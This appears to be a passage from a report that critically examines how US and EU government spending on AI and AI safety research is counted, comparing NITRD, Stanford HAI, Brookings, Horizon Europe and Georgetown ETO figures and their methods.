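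The $45 million is even harder to classify as safety spending. NIST describes its AI work as measuring "performance, reliability, and security", and only reliability and security clearly fit even a broad definition of safety. It makes sense to leave the money out of a narrow estimate and to treat it as an upper limit in a broad one. Cummings uses the label even more loosely, describing two new NIST partnerships with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, as an expansion of "AI safety infrastructure", although one of them is a center for using AI to make American factories more productive.

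Program names can also change while the work continues. NIST's request describes the Center's proposed work in terms of security, threats and vulnerabilities, and doesn't use the word "safety". A search for programs with "safety" in their names would find the AI Safety Institute and its $10 million but miss the Center, which has about the same budget.

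## Who compiles the figures for government AI spending

People who express US safety funding as a share of government AI spending often divide it by $3.3 billion, a figure for fiscal 2025. That figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which coordinates federal computing research and collects budget figures from the agencies that fund it. The number is official, but it was a budget request, and 41 percent of it was for programs not mainly about AI. The government has since published a figure for the same year that is almost $900 million higher.

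### How NITRD counts AI research

NITRD has reported AI research as a separate category since the fiscal 2020 budget request, after an executive order called for a standard method. It divides the funding into two kinds. "Core" AI funding pays for programs whose main subject is AI, such as machine learning or computer vision. The "AI crosscut" covers the AI-related part of programs that agencies list under 11 other headings, including robotics, cybersecurity and data management.

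The $3.3 billion comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), an earlier edition of the annual report to Congress on computing research. The table shows the amounts requested for three large agencies, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Core AI | AI under other headings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 309.3 | 807.7 | 1,117.0 |
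| NSF | 493.6 | 196.9 | 690.5 |
| DARPA | 313.8 | 0 | 313.8 |
| All agencies | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |

NIH, the government's medical research agency, had $309 million in core funding and $808 million under other headings, for a total of $1.12 billion. It ranks third in core funding, behind NSF and DARPA, but first in total funding, with a third of all federal spending on AI research.

More than half of NIH's $808 million comes from data management, and NIH seems to have calculated that part with a fixed percentage. AI makes up 30.5 percent of NIH's data management funding in each of fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 in the 2024 supplement, and 40.3 percent in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 in the next edition. Adding up individual projects would be very unlikely to produce the same percentage three years in a row. The higher percentage raised the AI part for fiscal 2024 from $400 million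 to $535 million, though NIH's total data management funding for that year differs by only about 1 percent between the two editions.

DARPA reports no AI funding outside the core category, even though most of its programs involve AI or autonomy. Its core AI funding was 22 percent of the computing research money it requested. NIH and DARPA evidently use different rules, so the size of an agency's AI total depends partly on how the agency classifies its spending.

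NITRD also wrongly describes these figures as "nondefense" on its website. About a fifth of the $3.3 billion was for DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. The figures do leave out classified research.

The better denominator for a safety estimate depends on what the safety figure includes. NITRD's examples of core AI include security problems unique to AI, such as the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals", which is close to the narrow definition of safety. Research on robots belongs under robotics. An estimator who counts only research on AI models should probably divide by core funding, but one who also counts the safety of robots or the privacy of medical data needs the larger total, because much of that research is outside the core category.

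### NSF's AI funding, up 3 percent or down 37 percent

NSF's total depends on the same choice. Its fiscal 2025 request was $494 million in core funding, or $691 million including AI research under other headings. NSF also publishes its own AI total, which matches neither of NITRD's measures. The table compares all three in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
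|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's own AI total | 635.7 | 655.2 | +3% |
| NITRD, core AI | 550.0 | 412.0 | −25% |
| NITRD, core AI and other headings | 824.9 | 516.7 | −37% |

The fiscal 2024 figures come from different budget stages. NSF's figure is from a spending plan, while NITRD's are final budget authority and include $31 million in supplemental funds for core AI. That $31 million is too little to explain why one measure rises while the others fall. NSF warns that its AI funding "may have overlap with other topics and programs", so it may count as AI some grants that it reports to NITRD under another heading.

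Estimates of safety's share of NSF's AI research could show a trend solely because of which total they use. If safety funding stayed the same, its share would fall slightly when measured against NSF's own total but rise by more than half when measured against NITRD's broader total.

### The newer official figures

The $3.3 billion was President Biden's request to Congress. In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council published the next edition of the supplement, which puts AI research at $4.19 billion for fiscal 2025, based on enacted appropriations. That is 26 percent more than the request. The new edition also lists $3.91 billion for fiscal 2024 and a request of $2.82 billion for fiscal 2026.

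The better total for fiscal 2025 is therefore $4.2 billion, although the government still labels it an estimate. The choice of 2025 figure also affects the apparent size of the cut proposed for 2026, because the 2026 request is 15 percent below the 2025 request but 33 percent below the newer 2025 estimate. Comparing the two requests is fairer, but it doesn't show how far actual funding would fall if Congress agreed to the 2026 request.

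The 2025 AI figure is 26 percent above what agencies requested, partly because NSF and NIH classified a larger share of their computing research as AI. Their totals for computing research were slightly below their requests, by 4 percent at NSF and 3 percent at NIH, but their AI totals were 29 percent and 13 percent above. Some of their research may really have shifted toward AI, but at NIH the change of percentages for data management explains much of the increase.

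The figures for fiscal 2024 changed even more. In November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council reported $3.01 billion in enacted funding, including supplemental money. By May 2026 the total for fiscal 2024 was 30 percent higher. An estimate of safety's share based on the first figure would therefore be too high by the newer count, even if its figure for safety spending was correct.

People still cite the older number partly because NITRD has been slow to replace it. In June 2026, a month after the new edition came out, NITRD's online budget dashboard still ended with the fiscal 2025 request.

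### What happens when others republish the figures

Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* is one of the more careful compilations. It explains the difference between core and crosscut funding, adds NIH's two amounts together, and notes that classified programs are missing. It also warned that nondefense agencies would probably receive less than they had requested, as happened with computing research at NSF and NIH.

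Federal Budget IQ describes the $3.3 billion request as what AI funding "is expected to be", which makes it sound like a forecast. Several of its charts combine AI with all other federal computing research. In one passage, the NIH figure for "IT and AI R&D" is $3.05 billion, nearly three times the agency's AI funding. A reader looking quickly for an AI figure could easily take the combined one by mistake.

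Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* republished only NITRD's core figures, giving $1.8 billion as the "total" for fiscal 2023 and $1.9 billion as the request for fiscal 2024. ExecutiveGov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* gave the fiscal 2024 request as $3.1 billion. Both copied government figures, but the AI Index left out about 40 percent of the request and did not mention that there was a second category.

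Press commentary often omits the details behind a figure. *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* (Willett and Hoffmann, 2025), an opinion article by two computer scientists in *Fortune*, puts annual federal spending on AI research at "well under $4 billion". It gives no fiscal year or source and doesn't explain whether the figure means core funding or the larger total. The description fitted the official figures available in February 2025, but the estimate for that fiscal year is now above $4 billion.

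### The AI Index's own count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles its own figures instead of republishing NITRD's. The AI Index team searched federal award records and added up money obligated through grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of contract. For each award, they counted only obligations made after AI-related activity first appeared in it. The total was about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, including $5.86 billion for 2024.

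The AI Index total for 2024 is 50 percent higher than NITRD's latest figure. Grants account for $5.05 billion of the AI Index total, so purchases of AI products explain only a small part of the gap. The AI Index attributes about 38 percent of the grant money, or $1.9 billion, to NSF. That is more than twice NITRD's figure for NSF and three times NSF's own. The most likely reason is that NITRD asks agencies for the AI portion of their programs, while a search of award records may count the full value of a grant that is only partly about AI. A multi-year grant may also appear in full in the year the agency obligates the money.

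Five totals for 2024 are therefore available, and all of them can pass for US government spending on AI:

| Compiler | What the figure covers | Amount for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Core AI research, requested | $1.87 billion |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2024 supplement | All AI research, enacted, without supplemental funds | $2.98 billion |
| ExecutiveGov | All AI research, requested | $3.1 billion |
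| National Science and Technology Council, 2026 supplement | All AI research, final budget authority | $3.91 billion |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | AI-related grants, contracts and other agreements | $5.86 billion |

The same safety program would be three times as large a share of the first amount as of the last. For safety research, the $3.91 billion is the best of the five because it covers research and describes money that agencies actually had. However, an estimator who finds safety grants by searching award records has good reason to use the AI Index's method without the contracts, which gives $5.05 billion, because the numerator and denominator would then count grants in a similar way.

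The AI Index's totals for Europe and the United States are also hard to compare, because only the American total includes grants. The European total is $3.7 billion over the same 12 years, and it excludes grants because the team could not find systematic data on them. The American total is $20.4 billion, of which $3.9 billion went to contracts. The two regions therefore look similar on contracts, but this comparison is weak because many European records show the maximum value of a contract instead of what the government spent. The European Commission's separate totals for AI research do include grants.

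On its summary page, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* contrasts the $20.4 billion in US public money over 12 years with $285.9 billion in US private investment in 2025 alone. Private investment is 14 times as large in that comparison, but 49 times as large as public spending in 2024.

Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, has a series on AI investment that covers investment in companies, such as venture capital and acquisitions. The series can't be used to total public spending because it isn't designed to capture government research funding. It also isn't designed to capture what large technology companies spend on their own research.

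### Brookings' count of federal contracts

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a much larger number. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

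Potential value is the most the government could end up paying. Much of it comes from contracts under which agencies place and price each order separately, so they may never spend the full amount. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the $91.8 billion. Denford and colleagues nevertheless call this a share of "federal AI spend", and they call the latest set of contracts the "2026 budget", though it is neither a budget nor a single year's spending.

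The contract total also mostly covers services and software that agencies buy for their own use, although some contracts may include research and development. A safety program's share of $91.8 billion would be about 28 times smaller than its share of $3.3 billion. The smaller share would mean little, because money the military spends on software wasn't available to a research agency for safety work.

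Even as a measure of purchases, the count exaggerates growth because it compares periods of different lengths. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 percent from the previous set of contracts, which totaled $675 million. That set covered about 20 months, and the new one covers about 30. Obligations per month rose roughly sevenfold, while the total rose nearly elevenfold.

### Longterm Wiki

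Some compilers publish figures whose origins are almost impossible to trace. Longterm Wiki is a website about AI risk whose pages appear to be largely machine-generated. Another site, the EA Crux Project, evidently carries pages from the same collection. The pages contain many tables of exact-looking amounts, and some of the pages display quality scores. One has the note "Rated 55 but structure suggests 87", so the scoring system seems to reward a page's layout as well as its accuracy.

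The totals on these pages are not evidence of what anyone spends. They are useful only as an example of what can go wrong when a compiler combines estimates without recording where they came from. Three pages give five different totals for annual spending on AI safety:

| Page and place on the page | Total | Government part |
|---|---|---|
| *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, overview | About $100 million | Not given |
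| *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, summary | About $500 million | Not given |
| *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*, funding table | $500–700 million | $100 million |
| *Safety Research & Resources* | $250–400 million | About $160 million |
| *Safety Spending at Scale* | $700 million–$1.25 billion | $100–200 million |

The first three totals are all on one page, Longterm Wiki's *Expected Value of AI Safety Research*. The page also lists $100 million from governments, which would be all of the world's safety funding if the overview's total were right. One table divides that $100 million among NSF ($20 million), NIST ($30 million) and DARPA ($50 million). Another attributes it to NIST, the UK's AI safety institute and the EU. The tables can't both be right, because the three US agencies in the first already account for the whole amount.

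The page doesn't name a program for any of the three agencies' amounts, and its links lead to general agency pages rather than to budgets or grants, so readers can't check the figures. NSF's $20 million, for example, could be either the Federation of American Scientists' annual figure for dedicated programs or the two-year total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

The highest total comes from the EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*. Its rows for companies, philanthropists, governments and universities do add up to the stated range. The only footnote attributes the estimates to the size of companies' safety teams, reports from three AI companies and databases of philanthropic grants. None of these would show what governments spend. The page also implies two different totals for current spending. It describes $1–2 billion a year as two to four times current spending, which implies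 $500 million, and $5–10 billion as five to ten times current spending, which implies $1 billion.

The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* puts spending by all government programs at $160 million. This figure might come from its table of government programs, which lists $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, $100 million for the British one and $50 million for the Canadian one. These three amounts add up to $160 million, so the total apparently excludes the table's fourth row, more than €100 million for carrying out the EU's AI Act.

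The rows have no links, and their dates are open-ended, such as "2023+". If any of the amounts is a commitment covering several years, the $160 million overstates annual spending. The same page puts public sector safety research at about $10 million, next to the 10,000-to-1 ratio of capability to safety spending. The amounts it gives for funders add up to at most $180 million, which leaves at least $70 million of its $250–400 million total unexplained.

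The government figures on the three pages all fall between $100 million and $200 million, but they don't confirm one another, because the pages belong to the same collection and none cites a budget document for its government figure.

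## Estimating the European Union's safety research under Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research and innovation program for 2021 to 2027. It has a budget of €95.5 billion, most of which goes to universities, companies and research institutes as grants.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much of this money pays for AI safety research, under either a broad or a narrow definition. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the digital policy organization Open Future, describes several earlier attempts to measure AI investment in Europe, but all of them concern AI as a whole. An estimator could take one of the totals for AI research and try to work out safety's share, or go through funding topics and projects one at a time.

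### The totals for AI research

Even the total for AI is uncertain, because the EU has no common label for AI spending. Horizon Europe has its own AI tags, but other EU programs use different categories or none. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) recommended that the European Commission, the EU's executive, create a common label for the whole budget. The Commission refused, citing cost and burden, and national governments backed the refusal in November 2024, according to Warso and Keseru.

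The auditors had to find AI grants themselves by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning". Other organizations used other methods, so their totals differ.

| Source | Amount | What it covers | How it identifies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | €1.0 billion | Horizon Europe grants signed in 2021 and 2022 | Terms in project titles |
| European Commission | €1.6 billion | Horizon Europe's plans for 2025 | Topics that encourage AI development |
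| European Research Executive Agency | €1.7 billion | One agency's projects since 2014, under two programs | More than 50 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords |
| Brandizzi | About €6.5 billion | Horizon Europe projects since 2021 | 39 terms in titles and descriptions |

The auditors' total is probably too low, since many projects that develop AI don't mention it in their titles, but it measures money that the EU had legally promised to particular projects. AI grants came to €1.4 billion in 2021 and 2022, including those from the previous program, Horizon 2020, and a separate digital program. This was €0.6 billion below the Commission's target.

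The €1.6 billion comes from the European Commission's *EU invests €7.3 billion from Horizon Europe to enhance its competitiveness* (2025) and is 22 percent of that year's planned funding. The total leaves out projects in which researchers chose to develop AI methods under a topic that didn't ask for them. For example, it would probably exclude an open grant to a mathematician for work on AI alignment.

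The European Research Executive Agency, which manages some of the EU's research grants, reports almost the same amount, but the two figures don't support each other. The agency's €1.7 billion covers about 1,200 projects over more than a decade. It includes projects that merely use AI, such as one that monitors wildlife, and the agency considers only about half of the projects potentially "very relevant" to AI research. About three-quarters of them belong to a program for training researchers.

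The highest total comes from a blog post, Brandizzi's *Horizon AI Fragmentation*. It searched 13,674 Horizon Europe projects and found 2,065 related to AI, with an average grant of €3.16 million. Multiplying the two gives about €6.5 billion. The search terms included "data analysis", "big data" and "supercomputer", so the total includes a lot of research that few people would call AI. The largest grant, €46 million, went to a railway project.

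Science|Business' *And the winners are* (2024) reported a far smaller total of €57.7 million for 297 AI projects between January 2021 and early March 2024. This total can't be right, because the same article lists €41.1 million in Horizon Europe AI grants to six universities, hospitals and companies, and another €20 million to Lithuania, which add up to €61.1 million. The reported total would also mean an average of only €194,000 per project. The error may be a misplaced decimal point, since €577 million would give a more plausible average of €1.9 million.

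*Putting money where your mouth is?* (Warso and Baumgartner, 2025) examines EU funding for digital technology more generally and concludes that it follows industry's enthusiasm for "disruptive" technologies too closely. The paper puts the budget of Cluster 4, the part of Horizon Europe that covers digital technology, industry and space, at €15.3 billion. This figure cannot serve as a total for AI, because Cluster 4 also pays for research on satellites and raw materials, and AI projects receive money from other parts of Horizon Europe, such as health.

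For a safety estimate, the auditors' €1.0 billion is the best denominator for signed grants, and the Commission's €1.6 billion is the best for a recent year's plans. Neither figure shows safety's share. The Federation of American Scientists found that 10 to 15 percent of US computing grants for AI went to trustworthy AI. Applying that range to the Commission's figure gives €160 million to €240 million for 2025, but assumes that European topics in 2025 resembled a sample of American grants from 2018 to 2022. One set of European topics gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

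### The January 2026 calls

On January 15, 2026, the Commission invited applications for €307.3 million in two calls. *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI* (2026), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes €221.8 million of this as funding for "trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) services and innovative data services". The other €85.5 million is for AI agents, robotics and new materials for sensors.

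Others repeated the description or went further. Bayern Innovativ's *New EU tenders for AI technologies* (2026) put the €221.8 million under the heading "Trusted AI & Data Services", although the projects listed there concern robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds. The Next Web's *Europe's €307 million AI funding call* (2026) presented the calls as part of a European approach that prioritises ethics and safety over capability.

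The phrase "trustworthy AI" seems to come from one of the "destinations", the broad headings under which the Commission's work program groups the topics it will fund. According to HaDEA, which manages the digital grants, this destination concerns the EU's market and infrastructure for data and for "trustworthy artificial intelligence services". The €221.8 million call also includes topics from two other destinations, on strategic autonomy and "human-centric innovation". A fuller version of the announcement, EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026), does mention strategic autonomy.

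Only three topics in the call come from the destination with "trustworthy" in its name, and none is mainly about making AI trustworthy. Two concern open-source software for the internet, and the third concerns access to data.

*Destination 3*, a set of topic summaries for applicants, gives budgets for most of the larger topics. In the table, the €98.8 million and €22.5 million are what remains of each call's budget after subtracting the stated topic budgets.

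| Topic | Budget | Closest link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **First call** | **€221.8 million** | |
| Generative AI for aerospace, drug development or telecommunications | €45 million | None stated |
| Virtual worlds | €30 million | None stated |
| Robot skills for manufacturing | €18 million | None stated |
| A network of AI research laboratories | €17 million | None stated |
| Quantum sensors, standards and computing | €13 million | None stated |
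| Topics without a stated budget | €98.8 million | Privacy, in the data access topic |
| **Second call** | **€85.5 million** | |
| AI agents | €38 million | Robustness and reliability |
| Robots for industry and services | €25 million | Safe interaction with people |
| Materials for sensors | €22.5 million | None stated |

No topic in either call has robustness, explainability, fairness or privacy as its main aim, so a strict count under the broad definition is zero.

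A broader count could include topics with safety as a secondary aim. The clearest example is the topic on AI agents, which calls for better "autonomy, robustness and reliability". But its stated goal is to extend what agents can do, through better planning, memory and reasoning. The Federation would probably have classified it as capabilities research with a secondary safety aim. Someone who worries about losing control of advanced AI might think more autonomous agents add to that risk.

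The robotics topic covers machines that can work safely next to people. This is safety in the ordinary engineering sense, and it fits the broad definition only if an estimator counts the physical safety of any system that uses AI.

The data access topic lists better privacy among its outcomes, but it mainly funds tools that automate compliance with EU rules. Applicants are also told not to propose "theoretic/research projects", and their technology must be almost ready for the market, so the topic fits poorly in a count of safety *research*. More than €40 million of the first call goes to the open-source internet initiative. That leaves less than €58.8 million for the data access topic and several others, so the data access topic's own budget is probably well below that figure.

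| What the estimator counts | First call | Both calls |
|---|---|---|
| Everything announced as trustworthy AI and data services | €221.8 million | €221.8 million |
| AI and robotics topics with stated budgets, whatever their aim | €80 million | €143 million |
| Broad definition, including secondary aims | The data access topic (less than €58.8 million) | €63 million, plus the data access topic |
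| Broad definition, main aim only | €0 | €0 |
| Narrow definition | €0 | €0 |

The zeros are for topics, and some of the projects funded under them may still include safety research. The network of AI laboratories will write its own research agenda, which could cover alignment or interpretability. If the winners of the AI agents topic spent a quarter of their money on robustness (an invented share), that would be €9.5 million. Applications closed on April 15, 2026, so an estimator could improve this count by reading the descriptions of the winning projects.

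Adding these calls to earlier totals could also count the same money twice. The €45 million topic on generative AI was already in the 2025 program, but the Commission canceled that competition and ran a revised version in 2026. The €1.6 billion that the Commission announced in May 2025 for that year probably includes the canceled version. Longer-term pledges can also be counted twice. In 2018 the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and the EU's digital program. According to Warso and Keseru, it later announced the same amount, from the same programs, as a new milestone.

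### Why a forum tally shows only $9.8 million

A tally of AI safety funding posted on a forum in 2026 has one entry for the EU, $9.8 million for the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act. The amount announced in January 2026 for trustworthy AI and data services is more than 20 times as large as that entry.

A stricter definition of safety doesn't explain this gap. None of the €221.8 million meets the narrow definition, at least at the level of topics, and that total never included the AI Office's money. The tally lists funding entry by entry, which makes it easy to include an office with a clear role in AI safety but also to miss safety projects inside a large research program.

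Horizon Europe funds the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network with a grant of €7.4 million for 2022 to 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors. Two other networks have "trustworthy" in their descriptions. ENFIELD, which covers trustworthy and environmentally friendly AI, received €11.3 million, and dAIEDGE, which covers AI that runs on local devices, received €10.7 million.

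The three grants total €29.4 million over several years. Counting all of it would overstate safety research, because energy efficiency and computing on local devices are separate goals. The case for counting ELSA's grant is the strongest, and that grant alone is not far below the tally's figure for the whole EU. The tally's $9.8 million is therefore too low a total for EU safety funding. The €221.8 million greatly overstates the safety research in the January calls.

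### Safety topics in the 2026–2027 work program

A draft of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) for Cluster 4 says the programme will help Europe lead in "making AI safer and more trustworthy" and in tackling the risks of misuse.

Safety appears much less often in the topics themselves. In the version that the European Commission adopted in December 2025, most of the AI topics are in the destination on strategic autonomy, and only one of those has a title that refers to safe AI. That topic, the EU Frontier AI Initiative, will fund "frontier AI solutions that are safe and computationally efficient". Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models, so this topic could come closer to the narrow definition than anything in the January calls.

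Applications for the 2027 round that includes the initiative opened on November 17, 2026, and close on March 18, 2027, according to Carleton University's *Cluster 4*, so a count of grants for 2026 cannot include any of the initiative's money.

The cluster's overall budget sets a loose upper limit on what the initiative could receive. Ideal-ist, which publishes information for applicants, puts Cluster 4's digital funding for 2026 and 2027 at €678.3 million. Less than €400 million of that remains after the January calls, and the initiative can receive only part of it because it also funds other digital topics, including robotics, photonics and data centers.

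The topic's full budget would also be a poor measure of safety spending, because its title describes building frontier AI, with safety and efficiency as requirements. A project could spend most of its grant on computing power to train a model and a small part on testing its safety. Until the Commission announces the winners, it makes sense to count the topic only in an estimate that includes secondary aims.

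Another part of the work program uses "trustworthy" more loosely. ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025) describes a €90 million call for "trustworthy AI applications" in science. Using AI to discover a new material is an application of AI even if the system is reliable, and the Federation's method would have classified most such projects as applications.

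### The limits of CORDIS

An estimator who wants to count projects instead of topics would probably use CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. It gives each project's title, description, dates and maximum EU contribution, and anyone can download the data in bulk. But CORDIS was not built to measure spending on a subject as specific as AI safety.

CORDIS uses machine learning models to sort projects into scientific fields based on their titles, abstracts and results, and its staff review the labels. Grant recipients can also review the labels, but the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission gave recipients no guidance on when to use the AI label. Only five of the ten AI projects that the auditors checked had that label.

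If that rate held for all AI projects, a search by label would miss half of them. Ten projects are too few to establish the rate, since five out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. The auditors also chose projects on the environment, transport and industrial robots, which the software may be more likely to label by application than by their use of AI. A search by label may miss a smaller share of pure AI research.

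The auditors also found that users couldn't search the labels for more specific subjects, such as generative AI. A search of project descriptions can find narrower subjects, but it also picks up adjectives the EU uses often. Brandizzi gives the record of a €6.9 million project called TrustLLM as an example of the data. The project's full title refers to "trustworthy and efficient" language model technology for Europe, so a search for "trustworthy" would find it, although the title describes a project to build language models. The same search might miss a study of how models fail if its description used only technical terms.

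CORDIS also records the full grant for each project, which makes annual spending look larger than it is. The 2,065 AI projects in Brandizzi's count have grants totaling €6.5 billion. They last 41 months on average and receive about €73,600 a month each, so if all of them had run at the same time, they would have cost about €1.8 billion a year. Spending in most years would have been lower because the projects started at different times.

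An estimate based on CORDIS would leave out money spent outside the research programs, such as contracts the AI Office pays for from other budgets and safety research funded by national governments.

Still, CORDIS has enough information to repeat the Federation's study in Europe. If 12 percent of AI projects were safety research, a random sample of 300, sorted by hand, would estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. The share of funding would be less certain, because grants in Brandizzi's count range from €75,000 to €46 million, and a few large projects could change the result.

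## Georgetown's finding that 2 percent of AI research concerns safety

The most quoted figure for safety's share of AI research comes from counting papers. In April 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *The state of global AI safety research*. It estimated that about 30,000 AI safety papers came out between 2017 and 2022, "only 2%" of all AI research. A companion article, *The state of global AI research*, put the total number of AI papers at about 1.2 million, which makes the share closer to 2.5 percent. ETO's current data imply about 3 percent, but ETO has not published that figure.

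### What ETO counts as safety

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found no authoritative definition of AI safety, so it wrote its own. It counts work as safety research if it aims to make AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. If developers haven't said what they intend, ETO assumes they don't want the system to do things that a reasonable outsider would condemn. Racial discrimination by a credit-scoring program is therefore an adverse side effect, and research on preventing it counts as safety research.

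| Usually counts | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Robustness, including defences against malicious inputs | Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Explainability | Most public policy research |
| Unwanted bias in AI systems or their data | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Monitoring and control of AI systems | Studies of AI research itself, such as polls of researchers |
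| Testing and evaluation for real-world use | Using AI to solve problems in other fields, such as crime |

Safety also has to be a paper's main subject. A paper doesn't qualify if it only includes a short passage on social impact or improves accuracy in general, even though a more accurate system may also be safer. When the subject is unclear, ETO leaves the paper out.

The Federation of American Scientists counted privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out, but ETO's definition is wider in other ways. It includes training for users, for example, and research on how AI systems work with people.

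ETO's rules exclude research agendas, so a strict reader might leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Omitting one paper would hardly affect the total, but ETO also says that papers are less likely to count if their main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for later work, and the narrow tradition has produced many such papers.

ETO doesn't say what share of AI papers would meet the narrow definition. The prominent groups of safety papers it listed in April 2024 dealt with topics that aren't specific to advanced AI: data poisoning (tampering with training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

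An earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), left out fairness and still found mostly ordinary machine learning. Toner and Acharya looked for technical work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal instead of being given one. They used CSET's map of research, which groups papers by their citations to one another. A keyword search produced 42 candidate groups. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by checking a random sample of abstracts from each. The eight groups contained 15,197 papers.

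The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Toner and Acharya warned that their groups included some irrelevant papers and missed some relevant ones. They didn't calculate safety's share of AI research.

### From 2,806 papers to the whole field

The Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate depends on a classifier described in the *Documentation* for its paper collection. Staff gathered papers that might concern safety, including AI papers in general and recent work from safety-related conferences and workshops. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as safety research or not.

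Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of these papers, and the two labels agreed 75 percent of the time. That isn't very high for a yes-or-no question, since labels assigned by coin toss would agree half the time. Careful readers using the same written definition may therefore disagree on about a quarter of papers.

A million papers were too many to label by hand, so ETO wrote 83 simple rules to guess whether a paper is safety research. Of these, 69 use words in the title or abstract, or the place or year of publication. To give an invented example, a rule might mark a paper as safety research if its abstract mentions "adversarial examples." The other 14 rules use groups of papers with similar wording. ETO tested candidate rules against hand-labeled papers and kept those with at least 74 percent precision, the share of a rule's labels that were correct.

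ETO added 15,000 unlabeled AI papers to the hand-labeled ones and used the rules to label the papers it had set aside for training. In tests, about five rules applied to a typical paper, and the rules conflicted on about a tenth of papers. Researchers call the combined results "weak" labels because they come from rules of thumb instead of a person reading each paper. ETO then trained the classifier on them.

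Finally, ETO ran the classifier on every AI paper in its Merged Academic Corpus that had an English title or abstract. The corpus contains more than 280 million scholarly articles, and a separate set of models had already labeled the AI papers.

Using publication year to classify papers could distort trends. If a rule treats recent papers as more likely to concern safety, it builds some growth into the count. ETO doesn't say how much weight the year carries. The classifier also appears to date from 2023, with no later retraining documented, so it may miss newer safety research that uses terms its rules don't cover.

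### How false positives distort the count

On test papers that staff had labeled by hand, 73.1 percent of the papers the classifier marked as safety also had that label from the staff (its precision), and the classifier found 79.8 percent of the papers the staff had marked as safety (its recall).

These scores don't measure the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection, because safety papers were much more common in the test. ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5 percent, which is the average score for both categories. One can work out from the three numbers that about 31 percent of the test papers were safety research and that the classifier wrongly marked about 13 percent of the others as safety papers.

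The classifier can't have made mistakes at that rate in the whole collection, or it would have put more than 13 percent of AI papers under safety. Most AI papers are presumably easier to rule out than the ones ETO chose for labeling. But the test doesn't show how much lower the error rate was, and even a very low rate matters when so few papers are about safety.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 AI papers, of which 200, or 2 percent, are about safety. A classifier correctly labels all 200 but also mislabels 1 percent of the other 9,800, or 98 papers, as safety papers. The resulting count is 298, about 50 percent too high, even though the classifier labeled 99 percent of the collection correctly.

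Real classifiers also miss some safety papers, which partly offsets this. If *m* is the measured share, *r* the recall and *f* the percentage of other papers that the classifier wrongly marks as safety, the true share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The table applies this formula to the measured share of 2.5 percent, assuming that recall was 79.8 percent in the whole collection too.

| Other papers wrongly marked as safety | True share of safety papers |
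|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.6% |

Even under ETO's definition, the true share could therefore be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 3 percent. ETO acknowledges that the model produces false positives and asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes its safety labels for papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research, according to its *Documentation* for that dataset. Outsiders could therefore narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the papers marked as safety research, reading the abstracts and counting how many are about safety. Checking the unmarked papers would take a much larger sample, because so few of them would be about safety.

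### Why the share stayed at 2 percent

ETO's 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that the yearly number had grown by 312 percent. Safety's share of AI research was still "about 2%", which ETO explained by the growth of AI research as a whole.

In the first edition, the yearly number of safety papers rose by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, while the yearly number of all AI papers rose by 121 percent. Safety's share of each year's papers must therefore have grown by almost 90 percent.

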